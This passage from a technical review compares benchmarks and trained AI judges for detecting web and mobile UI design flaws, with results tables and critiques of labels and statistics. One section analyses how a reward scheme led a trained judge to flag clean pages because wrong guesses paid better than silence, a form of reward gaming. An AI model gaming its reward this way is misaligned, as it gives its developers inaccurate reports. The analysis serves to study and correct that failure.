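| Non-text contrast | Field borders fade into the background | 0% | 64% |
| Semantic structure | A generic element poses as a button | 58% | 92% |
| Target size | A button is only a few pixels tall | 42% | 84% |
| Page language | The declared language is missing or wrong | 44% | 86% |
| Error identification | Only a red border marks an error | 31% | 89% |
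| *Deceptive patterns* | | | |
| Confirmshaming | The decline link induces guilt | 53% | 97% |
| Misdirection | "Subscribe" is bright, "No thanks" almost invisible | 3% | 55% |
| Hidden costs | A fee appears in tiny, pale type | 77% | 97% |
| Trick questions | A consent box uses a double negative | 62% | 100% |
| Forced continuity | A subscription page has no visible way to cancel | 29% | 95% |
| *Cognition and perception* | | | |
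| Similarity | Equivalent links look different | 43% | 90% |
| Von Restorff effect | Every button has the same emphasis | 16% | 75% |
| Miller's Law | A 15-item menu has no grouping | 49% | 54% |
| Hick's Law | A dozen buttons compete equally | 33% | 76% |
| Affordance | A clickable card does not look clickable | 49% | 94% |
| Fitts's Law | A tiny submit button sits far from its form | 3% | 36% |
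| *Visual composition* | | | |
| Spacing | Gaps between cards are uneven | 4% | 94% |
| Visual balance | Content crowds one side of the page | 39% | 99% |
| Container fit | A heading spills out of its button | 0% | 92% |

If the flaws were spread evenly, each principle would have only about 50 test cases, so differences of a few points between principles mean little. Some flaws in the table don't require a trained critic. For example, a short script can find every page that fails to declare its language. The critic reached 86% on that category, which also includes wrong declarations.

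Before training, the model did best on flaws that it could read in the text, such as hidden fees and trick questions, and worst on faded borders, uneven spacing and overflowing content. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had mostly ignored the screenshots and that training taught it to use them. That is plausible, but the critic could also have learned to detect layout flaws from the HTML. For example, the team's instructions for container fit recommend classes such as `h-80`, which makes a box 320 pixels tall, and the critic can read these classes in the code. Testing the critic without screenshots would have helped distinguish between the two explanations, but the team did not do this.

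### Why three principles stayed hard

Fitts's Law, Miller's Law and misdirection had the lowest scores after training. Mehta and colleagues point out that all three require comparisons between elements: the size and position of a button relative to its form, the number of items in a group, or the prominence of two competing options. They suspect that the screenshots were too small for such comparisons. The browser drew each page 1,200 pixels wide, and the pipeline shrank it to 448. The model divided the picture into squares, each covering roughly 86 by 88 pixels of the original page. A 24-by-24-pixel button fills less than a tenth of one square.

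This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Spacing, visual balance and similarity also depend on comparisons, and the critic scored between 90% and 99% on them. Counting menu items also doesn't require a sharp screenshot, because the HTML lists every item.

Side effects of the injections may have contributed. The instructions for confirmshaming specify a prominent button to accept the offer and a small grey link to decline it, which is close to the definition of misdirection. If the teacher found no misdirection on the page before the edit, the page is still labeled "clean" for misdirection. An illustration in the paper also marks one tiny button as a violation of both target size and Fitts's Law, so injecting the first flaw can create the second. The critic's training data would then contain similar designs with opposite labels. Deng and colleagues check for unintended flaws, but Mehta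 and colleagues describe no such check.

### One teacher for training and testing

The teacher screened the pages, injected most of the flaws and verified them for both the training and test sets. No person checked the labels, so the 84% score measures how well the critic reproduces the teacher's labels, including any consistent mistakes the teacher makes. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this. They also trained only one model with one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

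The labels for injected flaws are more reliable than the "clean" labels because the pipeline records each edit. But a flaw enters the dataset only if the teacher could both create and notice it, which removes subtle cases from the test. The "clean" labels are far more numerous and depend entirely on the teacher's judgment during screening. If the teacher missed a natural flaw and the critic caught it, the test counts the critic's correct detection as a false alarm.

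Human checks of similar data suggest that such errors could be common. For *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), one author inspected 481 items from another test with injected flaws and found 85 wrong labels. For *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 123 deceptive patterns for 55 live shopping and service websites, and at least one author tested and revised each pattern before 29 people used the altered sites. Of those people, 25 believed that the patterns came from the sites themselves.

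Designing and refining one of those patterns took about 30 minutes. At that pace, the roughly 17,000 flaws in the critic's training set would take 8,700 hours, which explains the appeal of an automatic check. But the test set has only about 940 flaws, and confirming them would take far less time than designing them.

Real screenshots with human-checked labels are an alternative to injection. In *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm on screens from more than 1,200 apps and websites. Several large models proposed the labels, and five user experience researchers checked and corrected them. The trained model answered 79.6% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of real screens, where guessing would give about 40%. This score can't be compared with the critic's 84%, because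 the flaws and the measure differ. Flawed screens were so rare that the team had to enlarge that part of the data artificially, whereas an injection pipeline can produce as many flaws of each type as needed.

Mehta and colleagues did not test whether the critic's performance transfers to natural flaws, and its results for misdirection are a reason for caution. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four language models generate 1,080 components for online shops without asking for deceptive patterns. People with interaction design backgrounds found at least one such pattern in 55.8% of the components. Of the instances they found, 63.2% were "interface interference", a broad category covering visual steering and hidden information. The most frequent form, using colour to push visitors towards an action, resembles misdirection, the deceptive pattern the critic detects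 least well. Guilt-inducing text, which the critic detects almost perfectly, belongs to a category that made up only 14% of the instances.

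## AUV-Bench: small design violations written with professional designers

Deng and colleagues built AUV-Bench, a test set from September 2026, using hand-written rules and detection scripts. Professional designers helped to write and review the rules. The critic in the previous section, by contrast, learned from a single large model that injected the flaws, checked them and decided which pages were clean. The flaws in AUV-Bench are also much smaller than the extreme violations Mehta and colleagues asked for. A typical one is a link in a row of five that is slightly bolder than the rest.

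AUV-Bench starts from 1,395 working web pages, which come from a crawl of 386 web domains, from earlier datasets and from language models. It tests models on scoring pages, finding flaws, repairing them in the code and generating new pages. The finding and repair tasks use the same 660 degraded pairs, which contain 1,209 injected flaws.

### Thirteen rules

Three senior designers, each with at least five years at large internet companies, helped to write a guideline on colour, spacing, layout, typography, images, shadows and consistency. Much of it consists of numbers. Gaps and element sizes should be 4, 12 or a multiple of 8 pixels, for example, and a page should use no more than one Latin typeface. Deng and colleagues kept the principles that a script could break in one visible place and check after rendering. This left 13 rules in five groups:

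| Group | Violations | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typography | Font weight unlike similar text; font size unlike similar text; an extra typeface; an extra text size; wrong alignment in a table | 713 | 59% |
| Layout and reading flow | An element out of line with its neighbours; information out of its usual reading order; a control outside its usual zone near the page edge | 267 | 22% |
| Spacing | Uneven gaps between similar elements; uneven gaps between rows | 137 | 11% |
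| Visual style | A container with different corners from the others | 53 | 4% |
| Colour | A component with a different accent colour; a colour that no longer fits its meaning | 39 | 3% |

A longer checkout page can illustrate four of the rules. The sizes are made up, but the changes follow the rules:

```
1. Font weight
   before:  five footer links at weight 400
   after:   one of them at weight 600

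2. Table alignment
   before:  five prices, all aligned right
   after:   one price aligned left

3. Container corners
   before:  five cards with 8-pixel corners
   after:   one card with 20-pixel corners

4. Edge zone
   before:  pay button 100 pixels from the right edge
   after:   pay button 400 pixels from the right edge
```

Weight 400 is regular type and 600 is semi-bold. The guideline permits both, so the bolder link is wrong only because the four similar links don't match. The same is true of the card with rounder corners. Prices should be right-aligned so that their digits line up and are easy to compare.

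The edge zone comes from Fitts's Law, which holds that people reach large, close targets faster than small, distant ones. Controls near the screen's edge are easy to hit because the pointer can't overshoot. The guideline therefore puts important buttons 5% to 12% of the screen's width or height from the nearest edge, or 72 to 173 pixels on a page 1,440 pixels wide. This guideline is more of a convention than the other three, and many good pages have a pay button in the middle.

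The 13 rules cover none of the four flaws from the first section (pale text, overlapping cards, an overflowing label and a dead button). The guideline includes the WCAG contrast limits, but Deng and colleagues did not turn them into a rule for injection.

### How a script applies a rule

Each injection has three steps:

1. **Check the page.** A script looks for the structure that the rule needs, such as a table or a group of matching cards. The page must also satisfy the principle already.
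2. **Change a few elements.** The script typically alters about 20% of the eligible group, in a mild or a severe form.
3. **Check the result.** A browser draws the page again and detectors look for violations. The pair stays in the benchmark only if the detectors find exactly the intended flaws, each is large enough to see, and nothing else on the page has changed.

The first step prevents two problems from the earlier datasets. UIClip's random noise could accidentally improve a page, and some of the "clean" input fields in the critic's training data already failed the contrast standard. In AUV-Bench, the original page follows the design rule that the script then breaks.

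Breaking a consistency rule requires changing only some of the elements. One semi-bold footer link is a violation because the other four show how it should look, but if all five were semi-bold, they would still match. The last step catches side effects, such as a bolder link that no longer fits on its line and pushes down the row below.

Scripts can detect every flaw in the benchmark, so a team that wanted its page generator to avoid these 13 violations could run those scripts on the generated pages and might not need a judge. The benchmark is more useful for testing how well a model detects small differences.

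The designers reviewed the rules, the size of the changes and the original pages. Deng and colleagues do not report asking anyone whether the original page in a finished pair looked better. Of the 1,209 flaws, 732 are mild, so some visitors might not mind them, or might take the bolder link for deliberate emphasis. AUV-Bench's strict procedure should leave fewer harmless changes than UIClip's random noise did, but its labels show that a page departs from the guideline, which does not necessarily mean it looks worse.

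The procedure also explains the uneven mix of flaws. Deng and colleagues set no quota for any rule. Almost every page has several pieces of similar text, while few have a suitable table or a colour with a fixed meaning, so typography has 18 times as many flaws as colour. A judge that missed every colour flaw could still get a high overall score. The 39 colour flaws are also too few to measure precisely how well a judge finds them. If a judge found half, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

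### Finding the degraded page

In the diagnosis task, a model receives screenshots of both pages in random order. It must pick the degraded one, name the affected groups from the table above, and draw a box around each flaw. Deng and colleagues cut long pages into slices instead of shrinking them, so small text stays legible.

AUV-Bench reports balanced accuracy for the first part of the task. This is the average of the accuracy when the degraded page comes first and the accuracy when it comes second. A model that always answered "first" would get 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%.

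The results for the seven leading models in the test, and for the best of the small open ones, are as follows:

| Model | Picks the degraded page | Names the groups | Locates the flaws | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 58.9 | 36.7 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 55.4 | 28.2 | 19.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.8% | 43.3 | 26.7 | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.2% | 42.7 | 6.5 | 2.9% |
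| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 79.6% | 36.2 | 7.6 | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.5% | 40.1 | 20.5 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.8% | 22.0 | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.7% | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The score for naming groups is the rate of correct reports minus the rate of false ones, averaged over the five groups, so 100 is perfect and random naming gives 0. The score for locating flaws is an F1, as in the previous section. The last column counts only pairs where the model picked the right page, named exactly the right groups, and located every flaw without reporting any extra ones.

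The best model therefore picked the degraded page about nine times in ten but gave a fully correct diagnosis for only 163 of the 660 pairs. Part of this gap comes from the strict test for boxes, which requires the overlap between the model's box and the correct one to be at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, or 30 pixels for a 90-pixel-wide link.

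Kimi-K3 and Grok 4.6 were almost equally good at naming the groups, but Kimi-K3 gave five times as many fully correct diagnoses because it drew better boxes. Poor boxes do no harm when a judge only has to rank pages, but they do when it has to identify which element a generator should fix.

The 91.1% is encouraging for small flaws, and newer models may well do better. But the test makes the comparison easier than it would be in practice. The model is told that exactly one page is degraded and is given the original too, so it can find the one place where the screenshots differ and decide which version looks odd. Two pages generated from the same description differ almost everywhere. The test also can't measure false alarms, and Sun and colleagues found that leading models reported flaws on 18% to 62% of clean real screenshots.

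### Several flaws on one page

About half of the degraded pages (334) have a single flaw. Another 266 have two or three, and 60 have four to six. With more flaws, the models picked out the degraded page about as often as before, or more often, since noticing any one of the flaws is enough. The share of fully correct diagnoses fell steeply:

| Flaws on the page | Pairs | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
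|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| 2 or 3 | 266 | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| 4 to 6 | 60 | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding and correcting every one of several interacting flaws. A simpler explanation fits the diagnosis results about as well. Suppose Claude Opus 5 diagnoses each flaw correctly 37.4% of the time, regardless of what else is on the page. It would then get two flaws right 14% of the time and three flaws 5% of the time. The totals imply that most pages in the middle row have two flaws, so the expected figure for that row is 11% to 14%, and the actual one is 13.9%. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 7% to 10%, against an actual 7.9%. The models may therefore be no worse at diagnosing each flaw on a crowded page. They simply have more chances to make a mistake. (The last row has too few pairs to say much, since 1.7% is one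 pair and 5.0% is three.)

### Repairs from the code alone

Claude Opus 5 repaired 75.6% of the degraded pages, three times its share of fully correct diagnoses. For the repair task, the models received the page's HTML and their own diagnosis in addition to the screenshots. When Deng and colleagues removed the screenshots for three of the models, Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate fell from 34.2% to 33.2% and Kimi-K3's from 57.3% to 53.8%. Only Qwen3.8-Max depended heavily on the screenshots, and its success rate fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

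A flaw of this kind is often easy to spot in the code, where one link has a different font weight from its four neighbours. A judge trained on the HTML of such pairs could learn to detect the odd value instead of assessing the design. That shortcut would fail on a generated page that uses a bad value consistently.

### Scoring one page at a time

In another AUV-Bench test, models score one page at a time from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, such as colour, typography and layout. The leading models agree moderately with professional designers, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 (1 would mean the same order). Qwen3.7-Plus reaches 0.57 and Qwen3.8-Max reaches 0.54.

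Deng and colleagues then had these two models score the degraded pages in the same way. The overall score did not change in 83.5% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus, with an average change of -0.006 points, and in 86.4% of cases for Qwen3.8-Max, with an average change of +0.027 points. Since the signs differ, one model must have scored the degraded pages slightly higher on average. Even the score for the aspect that the flaw affected usually stayed the same. For typography flaws, Qwen3.8-Max lowered its typography score by only 0.078 points on average.

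These figures limit how accurately single scores could rank the pairs. Qwen3.8-Max gives both pages the same score in 86.4% of cases, and guessing would get half of those right, or 43.2% of all pairs. If the other 13.6% were all correct, the total would be 56.8%. In direct comparison, the same model picked the degraded page 79.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that its scores did not reflect. Qwen3.7-Plus has a maximum of 58.3% with single scores and reached only 60.8% by comparing, so it had trouble detecting the flaws at all.

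The unchanged scores may be correct. Under the scoring instructions, a page gets 4 for typography if it has "only a few minor issues" with size, weight or line height, and a good page with one link too bold still fits that description. Deng and colleagues don't report asking the designers to score the degraded pages, but the designers' scores might not have changed either. A five-point scale can separate good pages from poor ones, but it is too coarse to register one small flaw.

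The correlation with designers doesn't reveal this problem because it depends mostly on large differences between unrelated pages. Landesberg (2026) measured the effect on chatbot answers in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing the highest-scored of four answers achieved just 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have.

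### The same gap in other fields

Only two models were tested on single degraded pages, and neither was among the best at comparing. Research on other kinds of output suggests the gap is more general. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) added errors, such as a shadow that falls towards the light, to image descriptions and generated pictures. People checked each change to separate real errors from harmless alterations. Four large models then either scored each item alone or compared it with the original.

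For pictures, with the simplest instructions, the score stayed the same in 46% to 55% of cases with a real error. In direct comparison, the models failed to choose the original in 32% to 36% of cases. When the instructions listed specific aspects to judge, these rates fell to 33–47% for scoring and 18–26% for comparison. So Khan and colleagues found the same gap as in AUV-Bench, but a smaller one. Their errors were probably easier to see than one bold link, and the study used pictures rather than web pages. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tested judges both ways on generated web pages and also reports a consistent advantage for comparison.

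Landesberg's results show that a judge can often identify the better of two answers even when it gives them the same score. When GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, but 3.9% tied when it compared them directly. Where the scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison identified the better one 78.5% of the time.

Comparison has its own weakness, since models tend to pick a winner even when neither option is better. When Khan and colleagues made harmless changes to pictures, the models' scores stayed the same in 55% to 68% of cases, but the models treated the two versions as equal in only 20% to 35% of direct comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge*, a 2026 study, reports a similar problem with text. Its judges picked winners between answers with almost identical scores and often chose differently when asked again.

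Allowing ties is not an easy remedy. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested image judges and found that a small open model called a tie in almost 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. Its accuracy on those cases was 54.9% with ties allowed and 83.9% without. Li and colleagues therefore ask the judge to pick a winner twice, with the order of the images reversed the second time, and count a tie only if the two answers conflict.

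### Consequences for a reward model

GRPO, the training algorithm from the previous section, compares each page with the others written for the same description. A page's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gives all four pages in a group a 4, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from them, even if one has a bold link out of place.

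Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *UI2Code^N*, avoid this by having a judge compare the pages in a group with each other. They trained a model to reproduce a screenshot as code. Each page that renders gets a reward of 1, plus 1 for every other page it beats and 0.5 for every tie. With four pages and a clear order, the difference is:

```
Single scores:  4     4     4     4
Advantages:     0     0     0     0

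Wins:           3     2     1     0
Rewards:        4     3     2     1      average 2.5, deviation 1.12
Advantages:    +1.34 +0.45 -0.45 -1.34
```

A group of 16 pages needs 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores, but this need not slow training much. In Yang and colleagues' training runs, the comparisons took 2.2% of the time, and writing and rendering the pages took most of the rest. A bigger concern is that the generator would learn from noise if the four pages in the second case were equally good and their order arbitrary, because the advantages would be just as large. Yang and colleagues' judge can also compare the pages with a target screenshot, which a judge of open-ended design lacks.

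The results for the two Qwen models don't rule out a useful reward model that scores one page at a time. Both are general models that followed written instructions and gave whole-number scores. A reward model trained with the pairwise loss gives scores with many decimal places, and training on each degraded pair pushes the two pages' scores apart. UIClip scores one page at a time and still ranked most of its degraded web pages correctly. However, it had trained on the same kinds of change, and many of those changes were larger than the ones in AUV-Bench. A slightly bolder link would probably be invisible at UIClip's low resolution.

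Even if a reward model's scores for single pages correlate well with designers' judgments, the model also needs a test on pairs that differ by one small flaw, with the share of ties reported alongside the accuracy.

### Do the injected flaws look real?

Deng and colleagues also tested whether their injected flaws resemble real ones. They collected 65 real flaws, five for each of the 13 rules, from public web pages, bug reports and community forums. They paired each with an injected flaw of the same type and asked three people without design expertise which of the two was artificial. On average, the three answered correctly 56.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the injected flaws have no obvious artificial traces and look similar to real ones.

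Three people and 65 pairs make 195 judgments, of which 110 were correct. If the judgments were independent, the uncertainty would be:

```
standard error = sqrt(0.564 × 0.436 / 195) = 0.0355
95% range      = 0.564 ± 1.96 × 0.0355     = 49.4% to 63.4%
```

The result is compatible with pure guessing, but also with a modest ability to spot the artificial flaws. If viewers recognise some flaws for certain and guess on the rest, an accuracy of 56.4% would mean that they recognise about 13%, and 63.4% would mean about 27%. The true range is probably wider, because all three people saw the same pairs and could all have noticed the same clumsy injection. If they had agreed on every pair, there would in effect be only 65 judgments, and the range would be 44% to 68%.

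The study rules out crude fakes that anyone could identify. It is weaker evidence about designers, who might notice more, and about models that read the code, where the edits may leave different traces.

It also doesn't show how often each flaw occurs. Deng and colleagues collected five real defects for each of their 13 rules, however common those defects were. Colour flaws make up 15% of the pairs in the study and 3% of the flaws in the benchmark, but neither figure estimates their share on real pages. The study excluded natural flaws that fit none of the rules, such as a missing feature or an image that fails to load.

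Running the detectors on a generator's pages could supply some of the missing information by showing which of the 13 violations the generator actually produces. A benchmark could then weight its flaws accordingly. Deng and colleagues ran the detectors on all 1,395 original pages and found 77,277 elements suitable for injection. The same scripts also flagged violations already on those pages, but Deng and colleagues do not publish a count.

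## ScreenProof: injected faults, clean pages and a test on real screenshots

In AUV-Bench, the judges saw both versions of a page and knew that one of them had flaws. A newly generated page has no earlier version for comparison and may have no flaws. ScreenProof, a benchmark Sun and colleagues released in November 2026, tests judges under these conditions. The judge receives a single phone screenshot and must either call it clean or draw a box around every flaw. Sun and colleagues also ran the judges on real screenshots of Android apps to compare results on injected and natural flaws.

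### One change in the page's code

Language models wrote the pages in HTML, covering 14 kinds of screen, such as a file browser, in eight design languages. A design language is the set of rules on colour, shape and controls that gives a phone maker's apps a common look. Two judge models compared each page with a summary of the official rules, and 80% of the 223 pages passed.

A script makes each flawed copy by changing one thing in the page's code. The browser redraws the page, and the script reads the changed element's position from the browser. That position is the box a judge has to find, so nobody needs to mark it by hand. The script discards the copy if the change isn't visible on the first screen.

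| Family | Flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General | 920 | Text runs off the screen; cards overlap; an image is missing; text is too faint; a single-choice list has two options selected |
| Local style, one property | 576 | One button has sharp corners among round ones; one icon comes from another set |
| Local style, whole component | 662 | An iOS tab bar sits at the bottom of an Android-style page |
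| Text layout (separate test) | 367 | Letters touch; a word breaks in the middle; a label ends in "..." although it has room |

ScreenProof's injected faults include counterparts to the pale text, overlapping cards and overflowing label from the first section, but not to the dead button, because a screenshot can't show that a button doesn't work.

Pasting a picture of a transplanted component, such as a tab bar, onto a screenshot can leave traces along its edges, and a judge could learn to look for them. The script therefore copies the component's code with all its styles, and the browser draws it together with the rest of the page. The designers who made flaws for *UI-Lens* (2026), another benchmark, avoided scripts because they might leave unnatural artifacts. They edited screenshots by hand in the design tool Figma, covering part of the image with a matching rectangle and typing an ellipsis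 on top. Editing the code avoids the edge traces without the manual work, but it is only possible when the page's code is available.

The text layout test also includes hard negatives. Wider letter spacing on one of three similar labels breaks the page's style, but if all three have the same wide spacing, the page is consistent and a judge should not flag it. A judge that has only learned to treat wide spacing as bad will flag both pages.

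### Why the test includes clean pages

A degraded pair always contains a flaw, so pairwise accuracy can't reveal a judge that habitually reports flaws that aren't there. If a judge reports five imaginary flaws on the original checkout page, and the same five plus the pale text on the copy, it still ranks the pair correctly because the imaginary flaws cancel out. They don't cancel out when the judge compares two unrelated checkout pages, or when a team sends every flagged page back for repair.

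The main test has 2,765 screenshots, of which 607 are clean (120 real and 487 generated). These are the results for five leading models and for ProofJudge, a critic that Sun and colleagues trained themselves:

| Judge | Clean real flagged | Clean generated flagged | General flaws found | Local style flaws found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
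| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

Boxes have to meet the same overlap requirement as in AUV-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 finds the most local style flaws, but it also flags four out of five clean generated pages. Sun and colleagues consider a judge usable as a first check only if it flags at most 15% of each kind of clean page. ProofJudge is the only judge that meets this limit and also finds flaws. (UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built to operate screens, meets it by reporting almost nothing.)

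Even a 9% false-alarm rate is a burden when most pages are clean. In the test, 78% of the pages have an injected flaw. But when two general models checked 64 of the generated base pages for general flaws, they found some on only 7 to 9 (11% to 14%). ProofJudge flags about half of the flawed pages in the test. Among 1,000 pages with 120 flawed, it would therefore flag about 60 flawed pages and 79 clean ones, so more than half of the pages it sent to a designer would be clean. Gemini 4 Argon would flag 158 clean pages and Claude Opus 5.5 more than 700.

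### Training ProofJudge

Sun and colleagues trained ProofJudge from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The training set has 17,285 labelled examples, of which 42% are clean and the rest have one to four flaws each. It includes 591 differences that a designer would intend, such as a selected tab in another colour, each paired with an example in which the same element has a real flaw.

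Sun and colleagues then discarded ProofJudge's findings on any page the model gave about a 1.1% or higher chance of being clean. They chose this threshold on separate validation pages. Without it, ProofJudge flags 25% of clean real screenshots and 58% of clean generated pages, but its F1 is still 0.46. So the threshold explains the low false-alarm rates, while most of the lead in F1 comes from training.

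Earlier versions learned to use an image's source as a shortcut. In one run, every flawed training page was generated and every real screenshot was clean. That model flagged 4% of clean real screenshots but 49% of clean generated pages. In another run, Sun and colleagues added 2,592 real screenshots, all labelled clean. That model flagged none of the flawed real screenshots in a later test, apparently because it had learned that real screenshots are always clean. A training set therefore needs both clean and flawed pages from each source. The final set includes 448 public web pages, some with injected flaws.

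Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to raise false alarms. An earlier ProofJudge, which checked pages against a named brand's rules, trained with rewards for correct boxes and penalties for wrong ones. Let p be the probability the model gives to the page being clean, c the penalty for a first box on a clean page, and s the penalty for silence on a flawed one. Apart from a small bonus for a readable answer, which cancels out, the rewards are:

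```
                 clean page    flawed page
silence          1.0           -1 - s
one wrong box    1.0 - c       -1 - 0.05

A guess pays if   (1 - p)(s - 0.05) > p c
that is, if       p < (s - 0.05) / (c + s - 0.05)
```

With c = 1.0 and s = 0.6, a guess has a higher expected reward than silence whenever the model gives the page less than a 36% chance of being clean, even if the box is certain to be wrong. The version trained this way flagged all 75 clean generated pages in its test. The reward was only part of the cause, since contradictory labels had already made the model more likely to flag generated pages. With c = 1.5 and s = 0, a box known to be wrong never has a higher expected reward than silence. False alarms on clean pages fell from 37% to 18%, but the share of general flaws found also fell, from 57% to 40%. In the F1 reward that Mehta and colleagues used, a wrong guess and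 silence both earned 0, so a guess could never earn less than silence. The final ProofJudge learned only from labelled examples.

ProofJudge's lead over Gemini 4 Argon, 0.48 to 0.37, is too large to be chance (the 95% range for the difference is 0.09 to 0.13). But the comparison favours ProofJudge, because the same scripts made the flaws in its training data and in the test, though on different kinds of page. The general models had only written instructions. The lead also depends on which pages the test includes, since ProofJudge and Gemini 4 Argon tie at 0.31 on the first 576. ProofJudge's cost advantage is clearer, at about $0.04 per 1,000 pages against $4.42 for Gemini 4 Argon.

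### Flaws that judges miss

The share of flaws found varies widely by type:

| Flaw | Number | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corner radius differs | 86 | 53% | 47% | 66% | 41% |
| One colour differs | 179 | 50% | 40% | 65% | 41% |
| One surface material differs | 123 | 45% | 54% | 71% | 44% |
| Component from another design language | 662 | 43% | 30% | 48% | 20% |
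| General flaw | 920 | 38% | 45% | 49% | 59% |
| Icon that visibly clashes | 19 | 26% | 21% | 32% | 16% |
| Icon that looks normal | 43 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last two rows come from a check of 62 icon flaws. Three AI judges saw only the flawed page and decided whether the icon looked out of place. For 43 icons, at least two judges saw nothing wrong. A typical case is a back arrow where the design language uses a chevron. ScreenProof's task treats the page as its own reference, so when a judge ignores these icons, the error is arguably in the labels.

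Untrained Qwen3.5-9B marked 44% of the normal-looking icons, far more than any leading model, because it drew about eight boxes on every page and some happened to land on an icon. Its precision over the whole test was 2%.

Many of the other local flaws are faint. A typical colour flaw in the test, such as a thin line inside a large control, changes only 2.6% of the pixels in its box. The colour flaws in ProofJudge's training set change about a third of the pixels. This difference may partly explain ProofJudge's weakness on local style.

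Finding a flaw also seems harder than recognising it. When Sun and colleagues drew a red box around a defect and asked what was wrong, leading models named it correctly in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. On unmarked pages, the five leading models found fewer than half of the general flaws.

The text layout test separates judges that compare an element with its siblings from judges that react to its appearance alone:

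| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flaws found* | | | | |
| Word broken in the middle | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Needless ellipsis | 81% | 81% | 82% | 96% |
| Letter spacing wider than siblings' | 41% | 59% | 80% | 46% |
| One word alone on the last line | 22% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| Lines further apart than siblings' | 18% | 35% | 35% | 0% |
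| Letters touch | 17% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| All 367 flaws, including types not listed | 47% | 54% | 72% | 43% |
| *Pages wrongly flagged* | | | | |
| Clean pages (75) | 32% | 49% | 80% | 15% |
| Hard negatives (71) | 56% | 68% | 96% | 13% |

The three general models flag hard negatives more often than ordinary clean pages, so they often flag spacing that is unusual but consistent. ProofJudge flags the two kinds about equally often, but this is informative only for flaws it can detect. It reflects real skill for letter spacing, where ProofJudge still finds 46% of the labels that differ from their siblings, but means little for line height, where it never finds the flaw.

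Almost all models miss most small changes. In the mildest version of the touching-letters fault, the script reduces letter spacing by 0.08 times the text size, or about 1 pixel for 14-pixel text. Gemini 4 Argon finds 3% of these flaws and GPT-6.1 Sol finds 9%.

### Using the findings to repair pages

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a judge's findings help a model repair a page. GPT-6.1 Sol received the code and screenshot of 85 pages, each with one corner radius, colour or material that didn't match those of sibling elements. It also received 40 clean pages, which it was meant to leave unchanged.

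| Help given to the repairing model | Flaws fixed | Clean pages changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 12% |
| The correct finding | 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon's findings | 55% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did best on the flawed pages without a judge's help. When it had a judge's findings, it was told to fix only the reported problems that were real, so a wrong or missing finding kept it from fixing the actual flaw. A judge could still help by keeping clean pages out of the repair process, although the 0% harm rate was measured on 40 pages and the true rate could be as high as 9%.

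The experiment may also make repair look too easy. In a first run, the injected flaw was a conspicuous inline style, and GPT-6.1 Sol found it just as often without help as when given the correct finding. Sun and colleagues discarded that run and moved the flaw into an extra rule in the page's stylesheet. They acknowledge that this rule may still be easier to spot than an inconsistency a generator writes itself.

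### Wrong labels

In the hand check mentioned earlier, 85 of the 481 labels (18%) were wrong. Some "clean" pages had a flaw, and some injected changes were hidden or still looked fine. Removing the mislabeled items changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01, and the ranking stayed the same.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because the 85 items equal only about 3% of the main test, too few to move the scores much. If the unchecked items have errors at the same rate, roughly 400 wrong labels remain. These would lower the score a perfect judge could reach, and the check doesn't show whether removing them would change the ranking.

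In a second check for natural flaws, three AI judges marked anything that looked wrong on 75 of the clean generated pages. On 13 pages, at least two judges marked the same place, such as a floating button that covered rows of a list or a send button cut off at the edge of the screen. Without these pages, ProofJudge's false-alarm rate on the generated pages in that part of the test falls from 11% to 7%, which means some of its apparent false alarms were correct. Gemini 4 Argon still flags 16% of the remaining pages and GPT-6.1 Sol 39%, so wrong labels explain only a small part of the general models' false alarms.

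### OwlEye: flaws from real Android apps

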